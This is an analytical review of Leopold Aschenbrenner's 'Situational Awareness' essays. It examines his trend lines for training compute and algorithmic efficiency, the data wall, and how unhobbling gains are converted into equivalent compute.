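# From Compute Trends to Geopolitical Forecasts in "Situational Awareness"

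## The essays and the argument in outline

*Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner, is a series of essays about the near future of artificial intelligence. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, starts from the growth in the computing power that companies use to train AI models. He argues that AI systems could plausibly do the work of AI researchers by 2027, and that far more capable systems would follow soon after. Governments would then treat AI as they once treated the atomic bomb. He forecasts a US government project to build such systems by 2027 or 2028, in a race with China that he thinks the United States must win.

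Aschenbrenner released the essays on June 4, 2024, according to *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024). The PDF is 165 pages long. On his website, he wrote that each essay can stand alone but encouraged people to read the whole series. The first essay projects AI progress up to 2027, and the second covers the step from human-level to superhuman systems. Four more deal with the industrial build-out, security at the AI companies, the technical problem of controlling superhuman AI, and competition with China. The series closes with an essay on the government project and some parting thoughts.

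Before working on AI, Aschenbrenner did research on economic growth at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and at Columbia, according to his short biography on a seminar page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024). He then joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on keeping AI systems under human control once they are smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over allegations that he had leaked sensitive documents on AI safety, according to university lecture slides, Rose-Hulman's *Situational Awareness* (2024). In the essays, he writes that he spent the past year at OpenAI on technical research into aligning AI systems, meaning methods for controlling and trusting them (pp. 105–106). He says the essays draw on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip" (p. 2).

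By September 2024 Aschenbrenner had founded an investment firm focused on AI, with money from Patrick and John Collison, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), cautioned that he was therefore not a disinterested party, and that most experts at the time did not share his view of where current AI models would lead. His forecast of trillions of dollars in spending on chips is also a case for owning chip companies, and he discloses that he bet heavily on Nvidia in early 2023 (p. 159).

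### Basic terms

Much of the argument is arithmetic on powers of ten. An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a tenfold change, so growth by a factor of x equals log₁₀(x) OOMs. Threefold growth is about half an OOM, thirtyfold about one and a half, and a hundredfold two (p. 20). Growth of half an OOM a year is therefore a little over threefold each year and a hundredfold in four years.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and researchers measure a training run by the number of FLOP it uses. Aschenbrenner takes his estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. They are about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, from 2023 (p. 20). The upper figure for GPT-4 is 10,000 times the figure for GPT-2, or four OOMs.

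Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If a new training method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computing power, "Situational Awareness" counts that as one more order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute (p. 23). Because the two factors multiply, their OOMs add. A hundred times more computing power and methods a hundred times more efficient give 2 + 2 = 4 OOMs. "Situational Awareness" separately treats "unhobbling", which means changes that release abilities a trained model already has, such as letting it reason step by step or use software tools.

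A training cluster is a linked set of chips, with its buildings and power supply, that a company uses to train one model. "Situational Awareness" estimates that the GPT-4 cluster had the computing power of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, cost about $500 million and drew about 10 megawatts (p. 77).

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many definitions. He uses the term for a system that "could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer" (p. 41). On the same page he also expects such systems to automate practically any job that people can do remotely. That is a much harder standard to meet, since a system might be superb at machine-learning research and still be a poor lawyer. His argument requires only the narrower ability at first, because he expects automated researchers to remove the remaining limits. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at intellectual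 work. He proposes no test for it, but suggests that the gap between such systems and an adult might be roughly like the gap between an adult and an elementary-school pupil (p. 47).

### The ten steps

Aschenbrenner does not number his claims, but they fall into ten steps.

1. The computing power behind the largest training runs keeps growing by about half an OOM a year. By the end of 2027 he thinks two OOMs beyond GPT-4 very likely and close to three plausible (pp. 19–21).
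2. Algorithmic efficiency improves at about the same rate, which adds one to three OOMs over the period, with two as his best guess (pp. 22–26).
3. Unhobbling brings gains of roughly similar size and turns chatbots into agents that can work alone on a project for weeks (pp. 30–38).
4. The sum is a jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he likens to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. A second such jump gives an automated AI researcher by about 2027 (pp. 38–41).
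5. AI companies run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million of these researchers, who compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. Superintelligence follows within about a year (pp. 46–56).
6. Single training clusters cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028 and more than a trillion by 2030, when one cluster would need over 20% of US electricity production (pp. 76–78).
7. A lead of one to three years in superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, one large enough to defeat or disarm every rival without serious loss. He compares it to the US-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War, and thinks it would probably hold even against nuclear weapons (pp. 127–130).
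8. China's leaders wake up to what is at stake. The country can then match the United States by building power plants and clusters faster and by stealing American algorithms (pp. 130–134).
9. No treaty holds while the race is close, because a country that broke it could gain a decisive lead within months (p. 137).
10. The US government takes charge of AGI development by 2027/28, in an effort he calls The Project (pp. 141–146).

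The dates are approximate. Superintelligence would arrive in 2028 if it came a year after AGI, but he also describes a slower path on which it arrives in 2028/29 (pp. 62–63). Near the end of the series, he has the government project starting in 2027/28 and superintelligence existing by 2030 (p. 154). The sum in step 4 is also approximate. Four years of growth at half an OOM a year each for computing power and algorithms gives four OOMs, but his best guess for the period is about five (p. 38). His ranges allow five if computing power or algorithms grow faster than his more cautious figures for each.

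All ten steps are forecasts. He describes his main claim about the government project as "not normative, but descriptive" (p. 143), although he also argues at length that the project is the only sane option. He argues that a US-led coalition of democracies must keep a healthy lead, say two years (p. 138). The coalition could use part of that lead for safety, for instance by holding back for six months at a critical moment. Once its victory was clear, it could offer China and other adversaries a deal: a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs, in exchange for safety rules and limits on proliferation. He thinks a lead of only two months would leave no margin for safety. To protect the lead, he wants much tighter security at the AI companies immediately and the big clusters on American soil.

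### How the steps depend on one another

The argument's ten claims branch rather than form a single chain, so some can fail without undermining others. The trillion-dollar cluster is the clearest example. Aschenbrenner thinks a cluster costing about $100 billion or less will probably be enough for AGI (p. 78). He expects the trillion-dollar cluster to train and run superintelligence, or to serve as a fallback if AGI proves harder than he thinks. If investors refused to pay for anything above a few hundred billion dollars, the forecast of an automated researcher by 2027 would still stand.

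The forecasts do depend on the earlier part of the build-out. Two more OOMs of training compute by the end of 2027 already imply a cluster that costs tens of billions of dollars, and he arrives at 100 million automated researchers by assuming tens of millions of chips to run them (p. 50). A spending slump in 2026 would make both forecasts less likely to come true.

Espionage is one of the routes by which Aschenbrenner thinks China could catch up, and one of his main reasons for expecting The Project. A model's weights are the large file of numbers that makes up the finished system, so whoever copies the file has the model. If China stole the weights of an automated AI researcher, it could begin automating its own research from far behind and wipe out the American lead (pp. 93–94, 133). He doubts that a private company could hold off a determined Chinese effort, and he writes that security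 alone would be enough to require government involvement (pp. 149–150). Proof that companies can guard their weights would therefore weaken both forecasts, but it would not rule out either one. China could still outbuild the United States, and he has other grounds for government control, such as the danger of leaving what amounts to a weapon under the sole command of a chief executive (p. 147).

Aschenbrenner's claim about treaties depends on the premises that a few months' lead can be decisive and that a rival is close enough to take it. Anyone who rejects either premise can also reject his case for giving up on arms control. His forecast of the Project depends on less than it seems to, because officials act on what they believe. He expects them to move once scientists and executives agree that AGI is near (p. 144), and they might do so even if the scientists were wrong.

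### Three kinds of support

The steps also rest on three different kinds of claim. A trend claim extends a measured series into the future. A conversion translates one quantity into another, such as computing power into the ability to do a job. A political assumption is a belief about what governments and people will do. The table provisionally classifies each step, though several mix two kinds.

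| Step | Kind of support | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training compute | Trend claim | Estimates of the computing used in past training runs |
| 2. Algorithmic efficiency | Trend claim | Nine years of data on image recognition, with less certain estimates for language models |
| 3. Unhobbling | Conversion | Better test results expressed as extra computing |
| 4. Automated researcher by 2027 | Conversion | OOMs expressed as levels of human ability |
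| 5. Superintelligence within a year | Conversion | Research effort expressed as speed of progress |
| 6. Trillion-dollar cluster | Trend claim and political assumption | Past growth in clusters; investors and regulators who let it continue |
| 7. Decisive advantage | Conversion | A technological lead expressed as military power |
| 8. China matches the US | Political assumption and trend claim | A change of mind in Beijing; China's record of building power capacity |
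| 9. No treaty holds | Political assumption | How governments behave when they fear falling behind |
| 10. Government takes charge | Political assumption | Comparison with the Manhattan Project and the Covid response |

Aschenbrenner would probably contest the entry for step 4. He writes that AGI by 2027 "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph" (p. 8). But those lines show effective compute, and no amount of effective compute is by definition equivalent to an AI researcher. He links the two by comparing models with schoolchildren, a comparison he calls difficult and flawed (p. 10). Effective compute could grow 100,000-fold on schedule without producing a model that matches a researcher, or such a model could need less effective compute than he thinks. Kannegieter objects to the essays at this point, arguing that the case for imminent AGI rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny.

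Unhobbling has a similar weakness. Aschenbrenner concedes that its gains are hard to measure on the same scale as gains from computing and algorithms (p. 32). The political steps in his argument rest on no data series. He bases his forecast of The Project on two episodes in which Washington moved late and then very fast, which is thin evidence for a date. An undated review, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, similarly finds his forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions.

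### How sure he is

The essays are confident in tone, often prophetic, and readers can miss how many reservations they contain. Aschenbrenner warns that AI companies are running out of internet text to train on and sees "a very real chance things stall out" on the path to AGI (p. 29). He calls the error bars on his 2027 date large (p. 41) and those on the powers of superintelligence "extremely large" (p. 67). He also admits that his story of how Washington changes its mind is "an extremely abbreviated account" (p. 145).

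Aschenbrenner makes his most general hedge in the last pages. He writes that he has "almost certainly" got important parts of the story wrong and that "the error bars will be very large" (p. 158). He offers "the single most likely scenario for the rest of the decade" (p. 159) but doesn't say how probable it is. When many futures are possible, the most likely one can still have a probability well below one half.

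## What the compute and algorithm trend lines measure

The first two steps of the forecast assume that the computing power behind the largest training runs grows by about half an OOM a year, and that algorithmic efficiency grows at about the same rate. Both have certainly grown fast, but the rate is much harder to establish for efficiency, because researchers can roughly count chips while they have to infer the quality of a method.

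### Training compute

Aschenbrenner uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, which are about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, about 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 (2020), and 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 (p. 20). The GPT-4 estimate is a range because OpenAI has not published the figure, so outsiders have to work it out from evidence such as the number of chips and the length of the run. Aschenbrenner's appendix cites estimates of 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips (p. 162). An A100 can perform at most about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If the chips ran for three months at a third of that speed, they performed roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which falls inside Epoch's range. The speed and the duration are guesses, however, and the top of Epoch's range is five times the bottom. That is a difference of 0.7 OOMs, or more than a year of growth at the trend rate.

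Aschenbrenner counts a 3,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute between GPT-2 and GPT-4, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) (p. 21), although the low end of his table gives 2,000. Over four years that is nearly one OOM a year, twice the rate he projects. He attributes the difference to a one-off jump for GPT-3, when OpenAI went from a small experiment to a whole data centre. He therefore uses the slower rate, which he says has held for about fifteen years.

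The growth rate varies with the period measured. Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites a 300,000-fold rise in the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018, or about 0.9 OOMs a year. Sevilla and Roldán of Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training compute for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, or 0.6 OOMs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) also uses this estimate. Half an OOM a year is cautious compared with these rates.

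Most of the growth comes from spending. "Situational Awareness" assumes in its appendix that computing power per dollar improves by about 35% a year (p. 163), which accounts for 0.13 of the 0.5 OOMs of annual growth. If training runs stay the same length, the other 0.37 has to come from spending, so the budget for the largest cluster must grow about 2.3-fold every year. The trend line therefore reflects investment decisions, and it continues only as long as companies keep raising their budgets. It also tracks the size of clusters more closely than the compute used to train models, because a company can double its cluster without doubling its largest training run if it uses more of its chips to serve customers or run experiments.

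No public estimate of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026 is reliable enough to extend Aschenbrenner's table. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* calls the OOM count "unusually well calibrated", but its evidence is test scores, new products and power plants. These are consistent with the trend in training compute but do not measure it.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Researchers measure efficiency by how much less computing power a newer method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Aschenbrenner's best data come from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs for testing image recognition. He cites a 2022 study by Erdil and Besiroglu, who found gains of about half an OOM a year between 2012 and 2021 (p. 23). Gundlach and colleagues report an earlier calculation by Hernandez and Brown that the computing power needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image recogniser from 2012,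 fell 44-fold by 2019. That is 0.23 OOMs a year, less than half the later estimate.

Evidence for language models is thinner. Aschenbrenner cites an Epoch AI study of systems from 2012 to 2023, which also found about half an OOM a year (p. 24). The researchers fitted a statistical model to hundreds of systems, assuming that efficiency grew at a steady exponential rate and depended only on the date. They estimated a 22,000-fold gain in total. One of them later conceded in an Epoch AI newsletter post, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that this approach treats every company's methods as equally good at any given time. He called one critic's rebuttal potentially "devastating" because growth might be up to nine times slower with a different treatment.

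Aschenbrenner also looks at prices. OpenAI charged about as much for GPT-4 at launch as it had for GPT-3, and about a year later Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash offered roughly similar performance for 57 to 85 times less (pp. 24–25). His most dramatic example is the cost of getting half the problems right on MATH, a test of high-school competition mathematics, which he says fell by nearly three orders of magnitude, or 1,000-fold, in under two years (p. 22). But in a footnote he gets this figure by multiplying a 20-fold drop by a 30-fold drop, which gives a 600-fold drop.

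Prices reflect the cost of running a model, and Aschenbrenner concedes that training may not have become cheaper at the same rate. Prices also depend on profit margins, newer chips and distillation, in which a company trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, raises the same objection to three well-known estimates that costs halve every six to eight months. Two of the estimates are for training and one is for running a model, so they don't confirm one another.

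One of the more careful price-based figures is still close to Aschenbrenner's. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate of how fast the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, is falling. After allowing for cheaper hardware, that computing power falls about 3.2-fold a year, almost exactly half an OOM. Pooling this estimate with three for training lowers the rate to 2.5-fold. For training alone, half an OOM a year remains a reasonable reading of uncertain evidence.

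### Redoing the sum

Aschenbrenner estimates that from GPT-2 to GPT-4, computing power grew by 3.5 to 4 OOMs and algorithmic efficiency by 1 to 2, for a total of 4.5 to 6. His ranges for the period to the end of 2027 add up to 3 to 6 OOMs, with a best guess of about 5 (p. 38). Five OOMs is the 100,000-fold increase he predicts near the start of the first essay (p. 9). It is also the basis for his remark that a company that needed three months to train GPT-4 could train an equally good model in one minute.

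Aschenbrenner's trend rates for compute and algorithms together give only 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) in four years, a 10,000-fold increase. He reaches 5 if he assumes the bigger cluster, which he calls only plausible, or if he starts counting earlier. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 but finished training it in August 2022. Counting from August 2022 to the end of 2027 gives 5.3 years, enough for 5 OOMs at the same rates.

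| Assumption | Compute (OOMs) | Algorithms (OOMs) | Sum | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend rates for four years | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10,000x |
| Trend rates from March 2023 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 | about 60,000x |
| Trend rates from August 2022 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 5.3 | about 200,000x |
| Larger cluster, best guess for algorithms | 3 | 2 | 5 | 100,000x |
| Low end of his ranges | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1,000x |
| High end of his ranges | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1,000,000x |

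Changing only the start date changes the result by a factor of twenty. There is a good case for starting in August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, since a model's methods and hardware date from its training and the essay's cluster table also begins in 2022 (p. 77). But then the later model must also be dated from the end of its training. If its developer took as long to release it as OpenAI took to release GPT-4, it would come out in the summer of 2028.

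Four years of growth at one OOM a year would make the coming jump 4 OOMs, smaller than even Aschenbrenner's lowest estimate of the last one, 4.5 OOMs. That undercuts the claim that the two jumps will be equal. It has little effect on the forecast date, because a shortfall of one OOM would delay it by only a year. The width of his own range matters more, because the difference between a thousandfold and a millionfold increase is three years of growth.

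### Newer estimates

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated algorithmic efficiency from benchmark scores. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability number, C, for each model. They then assumed that C = k log F + b, where F is the training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To isolate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, which gave an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models of their day, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

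Sixfold a year is nearly 0.8 OOMs, well above Aschenbrenner's 0.5. If computing power also grows 4.1-fold a year, the total over four years is 5.6 OOMs, more than his best guess. But the sixfold figure is very uncertain, because the estimate of k rests on three families of four models each, and the result ranges from fourfold to twentyfold depending on the family chosen. The full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold a year, which would put the four-year total anywhere between 2.5 and 9 OOMs.

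The Epoch AI newsletter post surveys this literature and finds estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year for pre-training, the main training run on large amounts of text. The post's own guess is about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fifty-fold. This guess includes post-training, the further training that turns the raw model into a usable product. As a simple check, the post compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3. Both used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies gains of two- to fivefold a year. Aschenbrenner's rate is therefore, if anything, on the low side of recent central estimates.

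### Whether one multiplier is enough

Effective compute counts a better method as a multiplier on computing power that is the same for training runs of every size. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption. They write the gain as a function f(C), where the new method needs only C/f(C) of computing power to match what the old method does with C. The assumption holds only if f(C) is the same at every scale.

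Many improvements do seem to give a roughly constant saving in computing power, but a small one. The researchers removed features from a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and measured how much computing power each one had saved. They also compared the Transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network. Together, the changes gave a 7.9-fold gain, while multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Adding up orders of magnitude (OOMs) from separate discoveries can therefore overstate the total gain.

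The gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers, by contrast, grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. When the researchers extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain over LSTMs. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch to Transformers and a better rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training text.

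If they are right, part of what looks like steady algorithmic progress is a side effect of more spending on compute. Suppose a new method's advantage over an old one grows with compute C as f(C) = Cᵃ, with a between 0 and 1. The new method then needs only C¹⁻ᵃ to match what the old one does with C, so the new method with compute X matches the old one with X^(1/(1−a)). If a is 0.2, every extra OOM of compute counts as 1.25 OOMs of effective compute. This bonus stops growing when compute does, so a slump in spending would slow both of Aschenbrenner's trend lines.

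The measured rate also depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever-larger Transformers that use "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the network for each piece of text. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at a constant factor of two when measured against an ordinary Transformer. A forecast that starts from GPT-4 already starts from a Transformer, so gains measured from a 2012 baseline do not show how much improvement is left.

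According to Epoch AI, the paper extrapolates its result from experiments that used less than 10¹⁸ FLOP to about 10²² FLOP, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the total. Gundlach and colleagues did not test better training data or anything newer than 2023. Their findings weaken the idea of a universal multiplier but do not show that progress since GPT-4 has been slow.

Better data may be the bigger omission. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the progress that computing power does not explain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared changes in model design from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a recent open model, with changes in public training data over a similar period. On what they call a naive reading, better data engineering explains most of the progress between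 2019 and 2024. Gundlach and colleagues are more sceptical, citing a study in which most historical web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. If data does explain much of the trend, the supply of good data limits Aschenbrenner's second growth rate as well as his first.

### The data wall

Aschenbrenner takes the limited supply of training text seriously (pp. 26–29). Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common Crawl, a large copy of the public web, holds over 100 trillion tokens, but removing duplicates leaves about 30 trillion. Companies can train on the same text repeatedly, but the research he cites found that the benefit vanishes after about 16 passes.

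Under the scaling rule he uses, data and model size grow together, so a hundred times more computing power requires about ten times more text. Ten times Llama 3's supply is 150 trillion tokens, or five passes over the cleaned web. By this rough calculation, repeating text might let a company use two more OOMs of computing power, though the text would become less useful with each pass.

His reasons for expecting companies to get past it are mostly indirect. Industry insiders are optimistic, and companies will spend billions on the problem. He also points out that a person studies a mathematics textbook slowly, discusses it and tries the exercises, while a model in training skims it once. Models could learn more from the same text if training let them practise. His example is AlphaGo, which first learned Go by imitating human games and then improved by playing against itself.

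Kannegieter replied that these are reasons for hope, not solutions. He cited an estimate that high-quality public text could run out around 2028, and noted that most tasks lack a measure of success as clear as winning a game of Go. He also asked how engineers could tell whether artificial data represents the real world.

Events have supported Aschenbrenner's view of how labs would get past the data wall. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, OpenAI's gains came from post-training and from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards success. This is close to the learning by practice that he described. But his sum counts growth in base models, so by his own accounting most of those gains belong under unhobbling.

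It is less clear that models now learn more from each example, as Aschenbrenner hoped. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that they have improved much at this and thinks that developers have mainly broadened and improved the data. If he is right, companies are spending money to postpone a data shortage. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that shortages of data would slow rapid AI-driven progress without stopping it, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner's own position implies.

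### "This decade or bust"

Aschenbrenner used to think it unreasonable to expect AGI in this particular decade. He changed his mind because he decided that people should be uncertain about how many OOMs AGI requires rather than about the year (pp. 43–45). Moore's law at its best delivered 1 to 1.5 OOMs a decade, while he expects about 10 OOMs of effective compute in this one. He expects a much slower pace after the early 2030s because spending cannot go far beyond a trillion-dollar cluster, chipmakers will have used up the gains from specialising their chips for AI, and researchers will have made the easier discoveries.

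If p is the probability that AGI lies within a given OOM, and v is the number of OOMs that companies cover in a year, then the chance of AGI in that year is about p × v. If p is roughly the same for every OOM, AGI is most likely in the years when v is highest. Suppose that AGI requires up to 20 OOMs more than GPT-4, with every amount equally likely. Five OOMs in four years would give a chance of about 6% a year and 25% in total. If growth then slowed to a quarter of an OOM a year, the chance would fall to about 1% a year. The most likely year would be in the late 2020s, even though AGI would probably arrive much later. Aschenbrenner accepts this distinction, and says only that the most likely year should fall around the end of this decade and that people can reasonably disagree about the median.

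The argument assumes that there is some amount of effective compute at which a model becomes AGI, meaning that it can do a researcher's work. But AGI may depend on a discovery, such as a way for models to keep learning from experience, in which case no amount of computing power would produce it with today's methods. Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder to whom Aschenbrenner dedicated the essays, has moved towards that view. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and the years from 2026 another age of research. Aschenbrenner could reasonably answer that money and talent for research are also growing unusually fast this decade, but his forecast would then rest on a guess about how often researchers have important ideas rather than on a count of OOMs.

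The work of Gundlach and colleagues raises a further difficulty, because progress in recent years spans more OOMs when the baseline is an LSTM than when it is a Transformer. Someone who spreads probability evenly over one scale therefore spreads it unevenly over the other. Physical computing power avoids this problem, and budgets for it cannot keep more than doubling every year for long. This gives Aschenbrenner a good reason to expect AGI this decade if computing power is the main thing missing, but much less reason if it is not.

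## Converting unhobbling gains into equivalent compute

The growth rates for computing power and algorithms describe base models, the systems produced by training on large amounts of text. Aschenbrenner argues that a base model has many abilities that its default use doesn't reveal. By default it only continues a text, and it has to answer a hard maths problem immediately, without working through the steps (p. 30). Unhobbling removes such limits, often with a fraction of the original training compute. To count unhobbling alongside growth in computing power and algorithms, one has to convert a better test score into an equivalent amount of compute.

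### How the conversion works

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) makes this conversion using the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to match the improvement a given technique produces on a given test. The calculation has four steps.

1. Train a model with compute C, as efficiently as possible, and measure its score p without the technique.
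2. Measure the score p* of a model that had the same training compute C but uses the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the technique would need to score p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the plain model would need five times as much compute to catch up, the gain is 5, or 0.7 OOMs.

Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step before it answers, is a simple example. Google trained versions of its PaLM model with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on the same amount of text, so their training compute was proportional to their size. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, chain of thought raised the smaller model's score by more than switching to the larger model did. The gain is therefore equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 9 (540/62).

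Davidson and colleagues examined fourteen techniques using only other researchers' published results. Often they could give only a lower bound on the gain, because a small model with the technique had beaten the largest available model without it. Most of the gains they could estimate were above 5x, and many were above 20x. The extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run.

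### The figures in the essays

The essays give figures for several kinds of unhobbling (pp. 30–32), but only three of the figures are expressed as compute or model size. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers people prefer. Scaffolding is software that organises a model's work, for instance by having one copy make a plan and another criticise it. METR is an organisation that tests what AI models can do.

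| Technique | Reported gain | Test |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Over 100x | Preferences of human raters |
| Chain of thought | Over 10x | Maths and reasoning problems |
| Scaffolding, tools and similar techniques | 5x to 30x | Various benchmarks |
| Better post-training, tools and scaffolding for GPT-4 | 5% to 20% to nearly 40% | METR's agent tasks |
| Scaffolding from the coding agent Devin | About 2% to 14–23% | SWE-bench, real software problems |
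| Later post-training of GPT-4 | About 50% to 72% | MATH |

The first three rows are 2, 1 and 0.7 to 1.5 OOMs. They add up to between 3.7 and 4.5 OOMs, a gain of 5,000-fold to 30,000-fold, which would match the growth in computing power between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Aschenbrenner does not add them up, but the total appears to support his remark that unhobbling gains are of "roughly similar magnitude" to the others (p. 32).

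### Why the sum has no single meaning

The size of each gain depends heavily on the test. The RLHF figure comes from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Davidson and colleagues estimate that RLHF and an earlier round of training on human examples were together equivalent to using more than 3,900 times as much compute (3.6 OOMs), as measured by human raters' preferences. They estimate a gain of more than 130 times on the three language tests where InstructGPT improved most, and found no gain on many others. They also warn that the preference figure is too high, because RLHF trains a model to please raters.

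Chain of thought varies in a similar way. To check the PaLM result, Davidson and colleagues used data from Anthropic models with 52 billion and 175 billion parameters. On seven of eight tests, chain of thought was equivalent to only 1.2 to 2 times as much compute, or 0.1 to 0.3 OOMs. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the calculation gave a meaningless number. Most of these tests involved less mathematics than the earlier ones, and Anthropic had probably balanced model size and training text better. Google had trained its largest PaLM model on too little text for its size, which made scaling up look less useful and chain of thought look more useful.

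The most extreme case is Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google trained further on carefully cleaned scientific papers. By fitting a curve to PaLM's scores, Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of 5 on GSM8K and 1,700 on MATH. When Minerva answered each question many times and submitted its most common answer, the estimates became 6 and 1.2 million. They thought some of these estimates were implausibly high. A huge gain can mean that a technique is powerful, but it can also mean that larger models score barely higher on that test, so even a modest improvement converts into an enormous amount of compute.

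The sum also counts some gains twice, because the range of 5x to 30x comes from the survey by Davidson and colleagues, which already includes chain of thought and RLHF. Even separate techniques may correct the same mistakes. When DeepMind added six improvements to a one-billion-parameter coding model, the share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of the six steps lowered the score slightly. Together, the six were worth about a sixfold increase in training compute. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the combined gain from several techniques is usually much lower than the product of their separate gains, as Gundlach and colleagues found for changes in model design.

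Gains also change with the size of the model. Chain of thought usually helps larger models more, so a figure from a 62-billion-parameter model may be too low for a later one. This also makes "equivalent compute" ambiguous, because the factor by which a plain model would need more compute to catch up is no longer the same as the factor by which a model with the technique could use less compute and still match the plain one.

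For agents, the calculation is sometimes impossible. A bare language model cannot browse the web or run code, and no amount of training compute would let it do so. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no figure for many kinds of agent. METR's result has a starting score of 5%, but converting the rise to nearly 40% to compute would require knowing how larger base models score on the same tasks, and the essays don't give those scores. This is unfortunate because METR's tasks are closer to a job than anything else in the table.

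Researchers can measure gains in base models more cleanly than gains from unhobbling. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* trained a small version of GPT-2 with and without certain improvements and compared the compute needed to predict text equally well. Researchers can use prediction error to score all such improvements, but unhobbling has no common score because it aims to make a model good at things other than predicting text.

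### Trading thinking time for training

Many unhobbling techniques save training compute by using more test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on a question. Chain of thought can require up to ten times as much compute per answer. With a scaffold called LATS, GPT-3.5 beat plain GPT-4 on a set of coding problems, a gain equivalent to more than 10 times the training compute, but each answer took about 80 times as much compute.

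Aschenbrenner expects one of the largest future gains to come from test-time compute (pp. 34–37). He wrote that in 2024 models could think coherently for only a few hundred tokens. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, that is a few minutes of work. A 40-hour week comes to 240,000 tokens, and several months to a few million. A model that could use millions of tokens well would have four OOMs more test-time compute. He thinks a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach it the missing skills, such as making plans and noticing its own mistakes.

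To estimate what four OOMs of test-time compute would be worth, Aschenbrenner uses a study of the board game Hex, in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play it with AlphaZero, a method in which a program plays against itself and searches through possible future moves. Jones then varied how many positions the program could search before each move. On a 9 × 9 board, ten times more training compute could replace about fifteen times more test-time compute at the same playing strength. Since log₁₀(15) is about 1.2, each OOM of training compute was worth about 1.2 OOMs of test-time compute. Four OOMs of test-time compute would then be worth 4/1.2, or about 3.3, OOMs of training compute. Aschenbrenner rounds this to three and compares it to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 (p. 37).

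His estimate depends on a similar relationship holding for language models. Jones offers one reason it might. Search at test time has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across every position the program might meet. Other kinds of work have the same difference, so most of them probably allow some trade between training compute and test-time compute.

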